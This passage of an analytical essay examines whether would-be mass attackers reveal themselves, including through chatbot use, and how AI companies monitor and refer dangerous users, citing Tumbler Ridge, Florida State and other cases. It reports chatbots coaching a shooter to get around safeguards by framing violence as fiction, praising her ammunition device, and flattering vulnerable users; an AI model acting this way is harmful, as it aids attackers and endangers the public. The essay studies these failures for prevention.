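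The Combating Terrorism Center concludes that the police could prevent the attack only because intelligence services had flagged the purchases. German officials gave the public more of the credit. According to the Associated Press report *Tip from public helped Germany foil ricin attack plot*, the head of domestic intelligence said that a telephone tip had helped confirm the authorities' suspicions. These accounts are compatible, because a report of extremist sympathies would rarely justify constant surveillance and the purchases alone might have had an innocent explanation, but together they were alarming.

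The assault complaint was the closest thing to an earlier offence, and nothing came of it. His wife's statement that they had been arguing about how to interpret Islam was a hint, but police would be overwhelmed if they treated every such quarrel as a sign of terrorism. One suspect in a later suspected ricin plot, in the German town of Castrop-Rauxel, had a much more serious record. The Jamestown Foundation's *Ricin's Round Two* reports that he had been convicted of attempted murder for drunkenly throwing a heavy branch from a motorway bridge onto a car. Neither the investigation nor his time in prison revealed any sign of Islamist radicalisation.

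The number of people the Cologne bomb could have killed is uncertain. *Ricin's Round Two* mentions an estimate of 13,500, but according to the Combating Terrorism Center, experts regard ricin as very difficult to use in a bomb. The case is better evidence about how someone prepares such an attack than about its likely effects.

### Groups, loners and insiders

A group planning a catastrophic attack should leave more signs than a loner with the same plan. Aum and the Rajneeshees had many people who could have talked. Groups also need money, premises and supplies, and they make enemies who may watch them closely. A loner does not have to recruit anybody or settle disputes over what to do.

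But groups can also suppress signs. Aum murdered followers who tried to leave, which gave the others a strong reason to keep quiet. A religious organisation or a company also has a lawful explanation for buying equipment in bulk. The signs may concern the group as a whole, while each member looks like an ordinary believer. Threat assessors usually begin with one worrying person, so they are not well placed to notice an organisation becoming dangerous.

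The Cologne plotter shows that it can be hard to tell a lone attacker from a group. Investigators believed that at least two people linked to the Islamic State had advised him online, one on the poison and the other on the bomb. They also alleged that his wife had knowingly let him use her payment account, and the Jamestown Foundation describes the bomb as the couple's joint plan. So he had a partner at home and online contacts whom intelligence services could have discovered.

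Insiders also have legitimate access to dangerous materials, so they don't need to make the kind of purchases that exposed the Cologne plotter. Ivins, if he was the attacker, already had anthrax and the machines to prepare it from his employer, and using them was his job. Even his late nights would have meant little to anyone who didn't know that a crime had taken place.

On the other hand, an employer knows who its insiders are and can check them. The New York Sun put the number of scientists working with deadly toxins in American laboratories at about 14,000. Suppose that one of them will someday carry out an attack, and that a check has a 50% chance of catching that person and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 140 harmless scientists, and on average about one in 280 of the people flagged would be the attacker. The check would predict poorly, but the list would be manageable,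 and removing someone's access to a laboratory for a few weeks does far less harm than an arrest. As with pilots, the danger is that scientists who fear losing their work will avoid psychiatrists or lie to them.

Checks would do little if many unvetted people could reach the same materials. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* describes spotty security and wide access to anthrax at the Army laboratory before 2001.

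The cases suggest that outsiders are probably easiest to detect when they are acquiring what they need for an attack, and insiders through conduct that would make anyone unsuitable for the work, whether or not they intend an attack. A petty criminal record doesn't seem to help much in detecting either group.

### How much can so few cases prove?

All four cases had precursors, if we count everything that somebody could have noticed and accept that Ivins was guilty. Even a longer unbroken run of such cases would not establish that catastrophic attackers always give themselves away.

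Suppose that researchers found ten comparable cases and that all ten attackers had shown signs. If the true share of silent attackers is p, the chance of seeing no silent attacker among ten is (1 − p) multiplied by itself ten times. The highest p that is still consistent with the evidence at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

Ten cases in a row with precursors would not be very surprising even if as many as one in four attackers showed no precursors. With four cases, the upper limit on that share rises to 53%. Researchers would need 59 cases, all with precursors, to bring it below 5%.

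| Cases, all with precursors | Share of silent attackers could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The calculation also assumes that the known cases are a random sample of all such attackers, which is too generous. Cologne was a foiled plot, so it cannot show how often signs exist, and the anthrax case depends on a disputed identification. Removing both leaves two religious groups and a limit of 78%. The remaining cases include no successful attack by a lone outsider.

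Some attempts may be missing altogether. Nobody outside Aum knew for two years that it had tried to spread anthrax, and it took about a year to establish that the outbreak in Oregon was deliberate. If a lone attacker had failed in the same way and then given up, there might be no record of the attempt, let alone of any warning signs.

The results also depend on what counts as a precursor. If quarrels, odd remarks and visits to a psychiatrist all count, investigators will find one in almost any life, and the share of silent attackers will be near zero. Ivins's poison story arguably doesn't qualify if only a disclosed plan counts, since it concerned a different victim. A finding that every attacker had "signs" is therefore of little use unless the signs are specified.

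### Would attackers with AI help leave fewer signs?

One argument is that AI could remove the steps that exposed earlier plotters. Aum needed trained scientists. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed several of its members in prison for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which describes years of mistakes and accidents in the group's weapons programme. Each scientist might inform on the group, and each accident might alert neighbours or police. With an AI model that could answer technical questions and correct errors, plotters would need fewer specialists and have fewer accidents.

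Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that few people have both the skill and the desire to kill on a huge scale, because acquiring the skill takes discipline and usually brings a career worth keeping. He worries that AI might change this by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of an expert. Such a person would not need to spend years in laboratories, where colleagues and security officers could get to know him.

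The opposing argument is that advice does not provide materials, equipment or practical skill. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that the success of past weapons programmes depended heavily on hands-on knowledge and teamwork, which written instructions could not easily replace. OpenAI, another AI company, wrote in 2025 that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier to biological attacks, although not an absolute one. An attacker with good advice may still have to obtain materials and practise using them, which can attract attention.

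The Cologne plot gives some support to each side. Sief Allah H. probably followed video instructions that a jihadist group had put online, which the Combating Terrorism Center takes as a sign that radicalised individuals can now produce such weapons from internet tutorials. But the instructions were not enough for him, and he asked other people for help. An AI model might have replaced those people, leaving no such contacts to detect, but the purchases, the attempts to reach Syria and the remarks that led somebody to phone the authorities would have remained.

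In the anthrax case, the most alarming signs came from Ivins's state of mind, not from a need for help. He already knew more about anthrax than almost anyone, and better technical advice would not have stopped him from telling a counsellor about a poisoning. AI therefore seems likely to reduce the signs that come from ignorance, such as recruiting experts and visible failures, more than those that come from anger, despair or the wish to be noticed.

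AI could also shorten the preparation. In the earlier illustration, cutting the planning time from ten months to three reduced the share of attackers who leak from half to less than a fifth. The figures are invented, but a decrease is a reasonable guess if leakage depends partly on how long someone spends planning. AI may not save that much time, because deliveries, practice and fear can delay an attacker who has all the information he needs.

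If Amodei is right, AI would also change who attempts these attacks. The new attackers might be more like today's mass shooters, about half of whom reveal violent intentions, than like disciplined specialists. The share who give some warning might then stay the same or even rise. But the number who give no usable warning could still grow. If they remained one in four while attempts rose from 4 to 40, there would be 10 of them instead of 1.

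Nobody can tell from these arguments how many signs will remain, because no one has yet been able to compare catastrophic attackers who used AI with those who did not. Where an attack still involves suppliers, relatives and colleagues, they would have the same chances to notice signs as before, and could miss them for the same reasons. An attacker who questions an AI model instead of a human adviser also creates a new record, which the company running the model may or may not keep and examine.

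## Would a would-be attacker's use of AI give them away?

Some attackers would probably have given themselves away. Since January 2025, investigators in the United States and Finland have found chatbot conversations in which people asked about weapons, targets or earlier killings before they attacked. In two cases, the conversations began nearly four months before the attack. But police found these few records only after the attacks. No AI company appears to have published evidence on whether users who commit fraud or harassment are more likely to be planning something worse.

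### Does telling a chatbot count as leakage?

In the research on leakage, the third party who learned of an attacker's intentions was nearly always a person who might have been frightened, argued back or called the police. A chatbot conversation is more like a diary, except that the chatbot replies. Meloy and O'Toole count a diary as leakage if a professional could have discovered it. By that test, a chat on a monitored service would count, but the same words typed into a model on the user's own computer probably would not.

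About half of mass attackers reveal violent intentions to other people, but the share who would reveal them to a chatbot may be different. An attacker who half hopes to be stopped may find it easier to confide in a machine than in a friend, while one who wants to frighten his boss or become famous gains nothing from a private chat. Some people may also tell a chatbot instead of a friend, so the warning would reach the company running the chatbot rather than someone better placed to act on it.

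Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada and concluded that chatbots are widening the scope of leakage, because users reveal violent thoughts and plans in long conversations. It also noted that anyone who sees an alarming post on social media can report it, whereas usually only the AI company can see a chat.

People confide in chatbots. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), about 61% of the conversations in which users disclosed a great deal about themselves to companion chatbots involved emotional distress, and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

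Neither finding concerns plans to hurt other people, which people have much more reason to hide. Still, some users tell chatbots about crimes. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) describes a student in Missouri who consulted ChatGPT after damaging 17 vehicles. Police obtained the conversation, and he pleaded guilty.

People are probably more careful when they know somebody may be watching. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a panel that pointed out private information in their messages. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy or become more cautious, though the effect may not have lasted. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) cites Jonathon Penney's finding that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related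 subjects after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Nearly all of those readers must have been harmless. Would-be attackers have more to fear from monitoring, but some are too angry or suicidal to care.

A chatbot may also make a troubled user more dangerous. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that she was seeing "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people get validation and practical help from a chatbot. Stanford SPIRALS, a research group, analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm and found that chatbots often flattered users and did not respond reliably to people in crisis. A friend might cut short a violent fantasy that a flattering chatbot would keep going. The company would then have a longer record of the user, but the user would also be more dangerous. Those 19 people had all reported harm, so their logs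 can't show how common this is.

### Statements of intent and traces of preparation

Careful planners may confide in nobody but still ask a chatbot practical questions, such as when a building is busy.

Schildkraut and colleagues found that 45 of the 175 shooters they studied (26%) had researched the location, for example by looking at schedules or building plans, and 44 (25%) had studied earlier mass shooters. Thirty had researched weapons, and 14 had researched the police response. In all, 99 had done at least one of the 13 kinds of research and planning the team recorded, and 65 of those had done two or more.

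Among all 378 perpetrators on the team's full list, not just those selected for their warning signs, the share known to have researched the location falls to about 12%, as does the share known to have studied earlier shooters. The true shares are probably higher, since much research never reaches the public record. Most of the shootings took place before capable chatbots existed, so the figures show what attackers wanted to know, but not whether they would have asked an AI system.

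Preparation is hard to spot because it looks ordinary. Students ask when a building is busy to avoid the queue, and hunters ask about rifles. Harmless people are less likely to state an intent to attack than to ask such questions, but so are careful attackers.

### Why harmless people write the same things

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that users may discuss violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous". A crime novelist needs a killer with a believable motive and plan. Journalists and students ask what past attackers did and why, as do people who admire those attackers. Someone in despair may write that everyone deserves to die without intending to hurt anyone. Such messages can be nearly identical to a would-be attacker's because the difference is in what the writer intends to do.

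A Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT about keeping a rifle working reliably and said he planned to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time". ChatGPT gave him tips and encouragement. He rightly presented this as a failure of the safeguards, but a monitor that flagged the conversation would have raised a false alarm, because the user was a journalist.

Requests for fiction are not always harmless either. CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, a teenager charged with killing his mother and younger brother in Massachusetts that August had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family. If they are right, the request concerned real people, but a company may be unable to tell a user's real relatives from invented ones.

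Cruder signals, such as toxic language, are far too common to help much. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of several chatbot platforms, found toxic text from users in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection tool. Most "toxic" text is only rude or insulting. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), 27% of the companion chatbot dialogues studied contained material that an automated tool scored as extremely harmful, and users usually introduced it.

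A reviewer can learn more from a user's whole history than from one message. OpenAI says some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. The records of recent attackers support this, though in some the pattern emerged very late.

### What investigators found after the attacks

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. Orlando Weekly reports that he and ChatGPT had exchanged more than 13,000 messages since March 2024, or over 30 a day. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he wrote in the months before the shooting that he was lonely and suicidal. He also asked what happens to school shooters in the courts.

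The suspect's most telling messages came on the last day. The New York Times' *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect* reports that he asked when the student union was busiest. Two hours before the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and minutes before it he asked how to operate a gun.

The gunman's questions on the last day would probably have alarmed anyone who read them in order alongside his suicidal remarks and his interest in school shooters, although lonely students and questions about campus crowds are both common. A company would then have had about two hours to flag the account, have somebody read it, work out who the user was and reach the police. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit described by PBS argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone who could tell the police. OpenAI denies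 that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting, and says it identified the account after learning of the attack. In April 2026, the authorities were still examining whether the gunman had planned the attack in advance (News4JAX, 2026). If he decided only that morning, his earlier messages could not have revealed a plan.

The Palm Springs case offered much more time. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in California, killing himself and injuring others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, records from an AI chat application show that he had researched powerful explosives in January. Many people ask what makes things explode out of curiosity, but Bartkus was also receiving the materials. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park had shipped him about 180 pounds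 of an explosive precursor and then stayed with him for two weeks while they ran experiments in his garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the two had met in fringe online forums.

A report from the AI company in January would have been weak evidence on its own, but police who checked it might have found the shipments, the same kind of sign that exposed the Cologne plot.

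A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school in Finland in May 2025. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report on court documents, says he had made hundreds of queries to ChatGPT over nearly four months, including about stabbing, hiding evidence and mass killings. ASIS International adds that he used a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan of attack. Of the known cases, this one best supports the hope that AI use could give an attacker away, because the queries went on for months and covered several stages of the path to intended violence, a combination few harmless users would produce.

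The Las Vegas case is more ambiguous. On 1 January 2025, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger shot himself just before his vehicle exploded outside a hotel. Fortune (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers had included warnings against harmful or illegal activities, so some of the questions evidently looked risky at the time. But people often ask about fireworks before New Year, and a chatbot may give similar warnings to many harmless users.

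The Massachusetts killings are among the few such cases from 2026. OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before that year's shooting. A lawsuit filed in March 2026 describes a different danger, alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot drew a Florida man into delusional missions and that he once came close, while armed, to carrying out a mass attack near Miami's airport. If that is true, a monitor would have needed to examine the chatbot's messages as well as the man's, because he may have had no violent plan when the conversations began.

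These cases came to light because investigators searched the attackers' records and found something, so we can't tell from them how often a search would find nothing. To find out, researchers would have to check the AI use of every attacker over some period, including those who never used a chatbot and those who used one only for homework. One threat assessor described to Mother Jones half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them with a risk of workplace violence. In these cases, investigators learned of the chatbot use only after they had begun looking into the person.

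### Does low-level misuse predict anything worse?

Lesser misuse of AI could also support the optimistic argument. A user who never mentions an attack might still draw attention by using AI for fraud or harassment, much as a driver stopped for false number plates might turn out to be a killer. Petty crime is a weak predictor of mass attacks, but misuse of AI could be a better one if fewer harmless people misuse AI than commit petty crimes.

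Fraud seems the kind of AI misuse least likely to reveal a future mass attacker, since a swindler wants money and usually has no reason to kill anyone. Threats and harassment have more in common with targeted violence. A Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women had used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend", according to court documents cited by Mother Jones. He was plainly a danger to those women, but nothing in that account suggests he was planning a mass attack.

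Repeated requests for forbidden help with weapons deserve separate treatment from minor offences, because they may be preparation for an attack. A company can take them seriously without assuming that people who commit minor offences also commit serious ones. But some users make such requests to test the model or to see what it will refuse.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) gives a reason to count different kinds of misuse separately. It examined 777,453 English conversations with 25 models and distinguished between hostility towards the model, attempts to trick or pressure it, and requests for harmful material. Attempts to trick the model tended to come in the user's first message, which suggests a plan, whereas insults and threats built up during a session, which suggests frustration. Hostility was 13 times as common with some models as with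 others, so a user's record of abuse may partly reflect which model they used.

That research followed behaviour within a session, not over months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users over time, tracking what they asked for and on which subjects, but it did not measure misuse. It also found that conversations starting from a shared template made up 39% of one large dataset. Anyone studying misuse in such data would first have to separate individual people from bulk or automated traffic.

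AI companies have better records. OpenAI says it considers past or repeat violations when deciding what action to take, so it must keep some history of them. But no company appears to have published how many users break the rules repeatedly, or what those users go on to do. Public reports on misuse tend to describe individual cases. The Star's *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report on banned accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and influence operations. These cases don't show whether a scammer is more likely than anyone else to plan a killing.

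The Florida State suspect's account may contain an example of the predicted pattern. Orlando Weekly reports that his conversations included graphic sexual descriptions of a minor, which would be misuse unrelated to any shooting. But AI companies often act against users over sexual material involving children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 250,000 a year at that rate. Even if all of the roughly 36 people who commit mass attacks in the United States each year were among those reported, about one report in 7,000 would concern one of them.

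The same limit applies to any common kind of misuse. The invented company has a billion users, 100 of whom are would-be mass attackers. If 1% of its harmless users have broken the rules in some minor way, that is about ten million people.

| Would-be attackers who had also misused the service | Likelihood ratio | Share of misusers who are would-be attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
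| 10 of 100 | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| All 100 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even the perfect association in the last row can't justify treating someone who misuses AI as a would-be attacker. As in self-selection policing, misuse might justify a second look, which adds little work if the reviewer would have opened the file anyway.

### How could researchers find out?

An AI company could compare the accounts of known attackers with those of similar users who had not carried out attacks. For each attacker, it might choose 100 users of about the same age, in the same country, who had used the service as heavily and for as long. Heavy users have more chances to break a rule, so without this matching, any difference in rule-breaking might only reflect heavier use. Coders would then record earlier fraud, harassment and attempts to get forbidden help as separate categories, without knowing which accounts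 belonged to attackers.

Fifty attackers would be enough to detect a strong association. If 1% of the comparison users had committed fraud and the attackers were no different, researchers would expect to find fraud in an average of 0.5 of the 50 attackers' accounts. If fraud were ten times as common among attackers, they would expect to find it in five accounts, and chance alone would produce five or more in only about one in 6,000 such studies. If fraud were twice as common (a likelihood ratio of 2), they would expect to find it in one account on average, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from chance. Assembling even 50 attackers with usable records might take years, and companies would probably have to pool their data.

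To study change over time, researchers could follow a large group of accounts from their first minor violation and count how many later moved to threats or weapons. The study would need users who received only a warning, because a company that bans people at their first offence never sees what they would have done next. Reviewers also tend to watch known offenders more closely, so they will catch more of the offenders' later misuse even if those users behave no worse than anyone else. Researchers could correct for this by checking a random sample of all the accounts equally closely.

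The study would also need a carefully chosen outcome. A second violation is easy to count, but it may show only that some people keep breaking rules. Police or court records would come closer to measuring violence, and an independent body could match them to accounts without giving the company a list of its customers' convictions. The study would still intrude on the privacy of thousands of harmless people.

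OpenAI may soon have more of the necessary data. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the company may temporarily pause accounts after several chats in which the user appears to fixate on violence, so it will have to count such chats for each account. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Outsiders would learn far more from figures on how many paused users stopped, continued or moved to more serious threats than from another total of banned accounts.

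### What monitoring can't see

An AI company can monitor only its own service, and it may choose not to monitor all of it. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI has more than nine million users on business plans, whose terms largely keep the company from seeing their conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to check these conversations for safety, but an AI expert at a large technology company called such accounts "often just a total blind spot".

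They make up only about 1% of ChatGPT's users, but they may matter more than their number suggests, because a scientist with access to dangerous organisms may well use an AI system through an employer. The employer would know far more than the AI company about what the scientist could access, and might be able to examine the conversations, but it would have to choose to do so.

Open-weight models create a larger gap. Their developers publish the trained model, and anyone with suitable equipment can run a copy privately, so the developer never receives the conversations and can't monitor them. People choose these models for ordinary reasons such as cost and the protection of medical or legal records, so using one is not a sign of bad intent. Capable open-weight models are already in circulation, and a rule requiring companies to monitor their services would not cover private copies.

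How much this matters depends on who uses them. Suppose that 90% of would-be attackers show some precursor, 30% of those reveal one in their use of AI, 70% of that group do so on a monitored service, and the monitor picks out half of those. It would notice about 9% of would-be attackers:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.09

If half of the people on monitored services moved to private models, the figure would fall to under 5%, assuming those who moved were no harder to detect than those who stayed. If mostly careful planners left, the monitor would lose fewer people it could have caught, but more of those most capable of a catastrophic attack.

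## What have AI companies done about users who seemed dangerous?

AI companies have usually closed the account and told nobody else. But OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, and at least two referrals by AI companies have led to arrests. In the best-known case, OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 and decided not to report it to the police. About eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

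### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. Automated systems search users' messages and behaviour for possible violations. Trained staff then review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying why somebody wrote it. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.

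OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply. Staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. Most users banned for violence are not reported to the police, and they can appeal. If a user seems to be in distress, ChatGPT suggests crisis services, and in rare cases OpenAI alerts the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

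The deeper investigation resembles behavioural threat assessment, except that the investigators have little besides the chats.

Anthropic seems to work in much the same order. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a case in which the company's software flagged a conversation with its chatbot Claude, an employee read the conversation, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Google's general policy on government requests allows it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, such as from a school shooting or bomb threat. The policy covers all of Google's services and doesn't specify what would lead the company to act on a conversation with its chatbot. Anthropic has published counts of the accounts it bans and the appeals it grants, but neither company appears to publish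 how many users it reports to the police over violence.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI first flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI banned the account but decided that it did not meet the threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

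On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and criticises the company for not mentioning the town in a description of its safety process published a few days later. OpenAI has said it would now refer such a user account to the police.

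#### What happened inside the company

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's employees reviewed the account, or that the company banned it without telling the police. The province of British Columbia, which sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026, also alleges that the reviewers recommended informing the RCMP, Canada's national police force, and that the company's leaders refused. Bot Mutiny traces this claim to OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. No court has tested it, as Weichel (2026) points out in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

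If the claim is true, it would help to know how often the reviewers made such recommendations. Overruling them would look reckless if they had recommended calling the police about only three accounts that year, but more like an ordinary mistake if they had recommended it for 3,000 and nearly all of those users had turned out to be harmless.

Survivors of the shooting make a stronger claim than the province does. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school sued OpenAI on 2 September, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The undisputed facts don't establish this, because a company can ban somebody for alarming conversations about guns without knowing of a plan.

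By then, OpenAI faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province wants damages to help pay for a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

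OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the local police, schools, gun regulation and mental health treatment. In November it added that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument concerns what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter and has less bearing on whether the company should have called the police.

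#### The chat logs

OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations secret. On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the company had given no specific and compelling reason for sealing them all, and neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal them.

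Until the release, the best public evidence is two articles in Mother Jones, at least one of which relies on unnamed sources. The magazine reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) adds that the chatbot reportedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom.

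If these exchanges took place before the ban, OpenAI will find it very hard to defend its decision not to call the police. If most took place on the second account, the worse failure was that a person banned over violence could return and carry on for months. OpenAI said in April that it tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, but anyone with another email address can try.

#### Would a report have stopped the attack?

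British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but other attackers, such as the Parkland gunman, went ahead after someone had reported them. The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had already visited the household several times over the shooter's mental health, and had once seized guns there that were later returned to their owner.

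The strongest reason to think a report would have helped is that officers who knew about the earlier visits would have found conversations about gun violence far more alarming than the reviewers in California did, who probably did not know about them. But the police had seen serious signs themselves, and the shooter was still free to attack. To prevent the attack, a report in June would have had to lead to supervision that lasted until February.

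The ban did even less to protect anyone, because the user learned that the company had noticed her, but the company didn't tell anybody who could have checked on her or removed a gun from the house.

### How high should the threshold be?

OpenAI's requirement that a danger be imminent is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Secret Service's advice to act on concerning behaviour without waiting for a direct and specific threat. Many of the attackers the agency studied had said something concerning years before they struck, and few ever mentioned a time. A reviewer who waits for an imminent danger will therefore miss many attackers. For example, a reviewer who reads a conversation eight months before a shooting may correctly conclude that no attack is imminent.

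The rule dates back to at least 2025, when Gizmodo reported OpenAI's statement that it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The April 2026 wording is looser because it does not require the user to discuss the timing of an attack. But it still requires the danger to be imminent, and reviewers who don't know the timing will often have to guess whether an attack is imminent.

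In the company's defence, the Secret Service wrote its advice for people who can respond gently, such as teachers, whereas the main way for an AI company to involve anyone else is to contact the police.

OpenAI has begun to add milder options. Since July 2026, according to Constantin, it has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. According to Judge Corley's ruling, the Tumbler Ridge shooter told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, so an alert like this might have reached a parent if their accounts were linked. In April OpenAI also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support, though this will do little about anyone who intends to keep a plan secret.

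Some of the new measures don't involve judging individual users. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason, and will not reconstruct how an attacker obtained his weapons. This could deny a would-be attacker some help without putting innocent people under suspicion. It also makes ChatGPT less useful to historians and journalists, and does not help the company identify dangerous users.

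If a company's only option is to report users to the police, lowering the threshold for reporting finds more attackers but produces false alarms at an increasing rate. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company bans 10,000 people for violence in a year, and ten of them will attack somebody unless stopped.

| Whom the company refers | People referred | Would-be attackers found | Extra harmless people referred for each extra attacker found |
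|---|---|---|---|
| Those who seem an imminent and credible danger | 200 | 4 | 49 |
| Those who seem a credible danger, imminent or not | 2,000 | 8 | 449 |
| Everyone it bans for violence | 10,000 | 10 | 3,999 |

The last column rises because reviewers refer the most alarming people first. Lowering the threshold from the first rule to the second would double the number of attackers found, and might be worthwhile if the police responded discreetly. The third rule would find only two more attackers while adding 8,000 reports, which would make the others harder to pick out and could even make things worse. The FBI failed to pass on a detailed warning about the Parkland gunman, and it would not handle such warnings better if it had many more to sort through.

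OpenAI has said that it would now refer an account like the Tumbler Ridge shooter's, which means it has accepted a lower threshold for referral. It has not published enough to show how much lower the new threshold is.

### Referrals that led to arrests

In autumn 2026, police in Bonita Springs, Florida, arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic had reported her. According to Wilkins, she faces a charge of making a written threat, a serious crime in Florida, and the sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary".

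Her words may well count as leakage, as some diaries do. It is less clear whether they amount to a threat, since she apparently did not expect anyone at the sheriff's office to read them. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden distinguish making a threat from posing one, and the police had reason to find out whether she posed a threat even if she had never meant to make one. But prosecuting people for what they write in a diary may teach others to keep quiet.

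*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) identifies two cases of its own that OpenAI has pointed to. In the first, a Brazilian farmer aged 36 had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

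His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because a remark about killing somebody could be an unprompted plan or the answer to a question in a story the chatbot was helping to write, and investigators can't tell which from his messages alone. The replies could also show whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

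The second is a cyberstalking case from South Palm Beach, Florida. Referrals may do the most good in cases like this, because a stalker usually has a particular victim the police can warn.

None of these cases shows that a company has detected somebody planning a catastrophic attack. The woman in Bonita Springs allegedly planned to attack a sheriff's office, the farmer allegedly planned to attack his son and police officers, and the South Palm Beach case concerned cyberstalking. There is no publicly known case in which monitoring exposed somebody planning a catastrophic attack, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company or the police might keep such a case secret while they investigated it.

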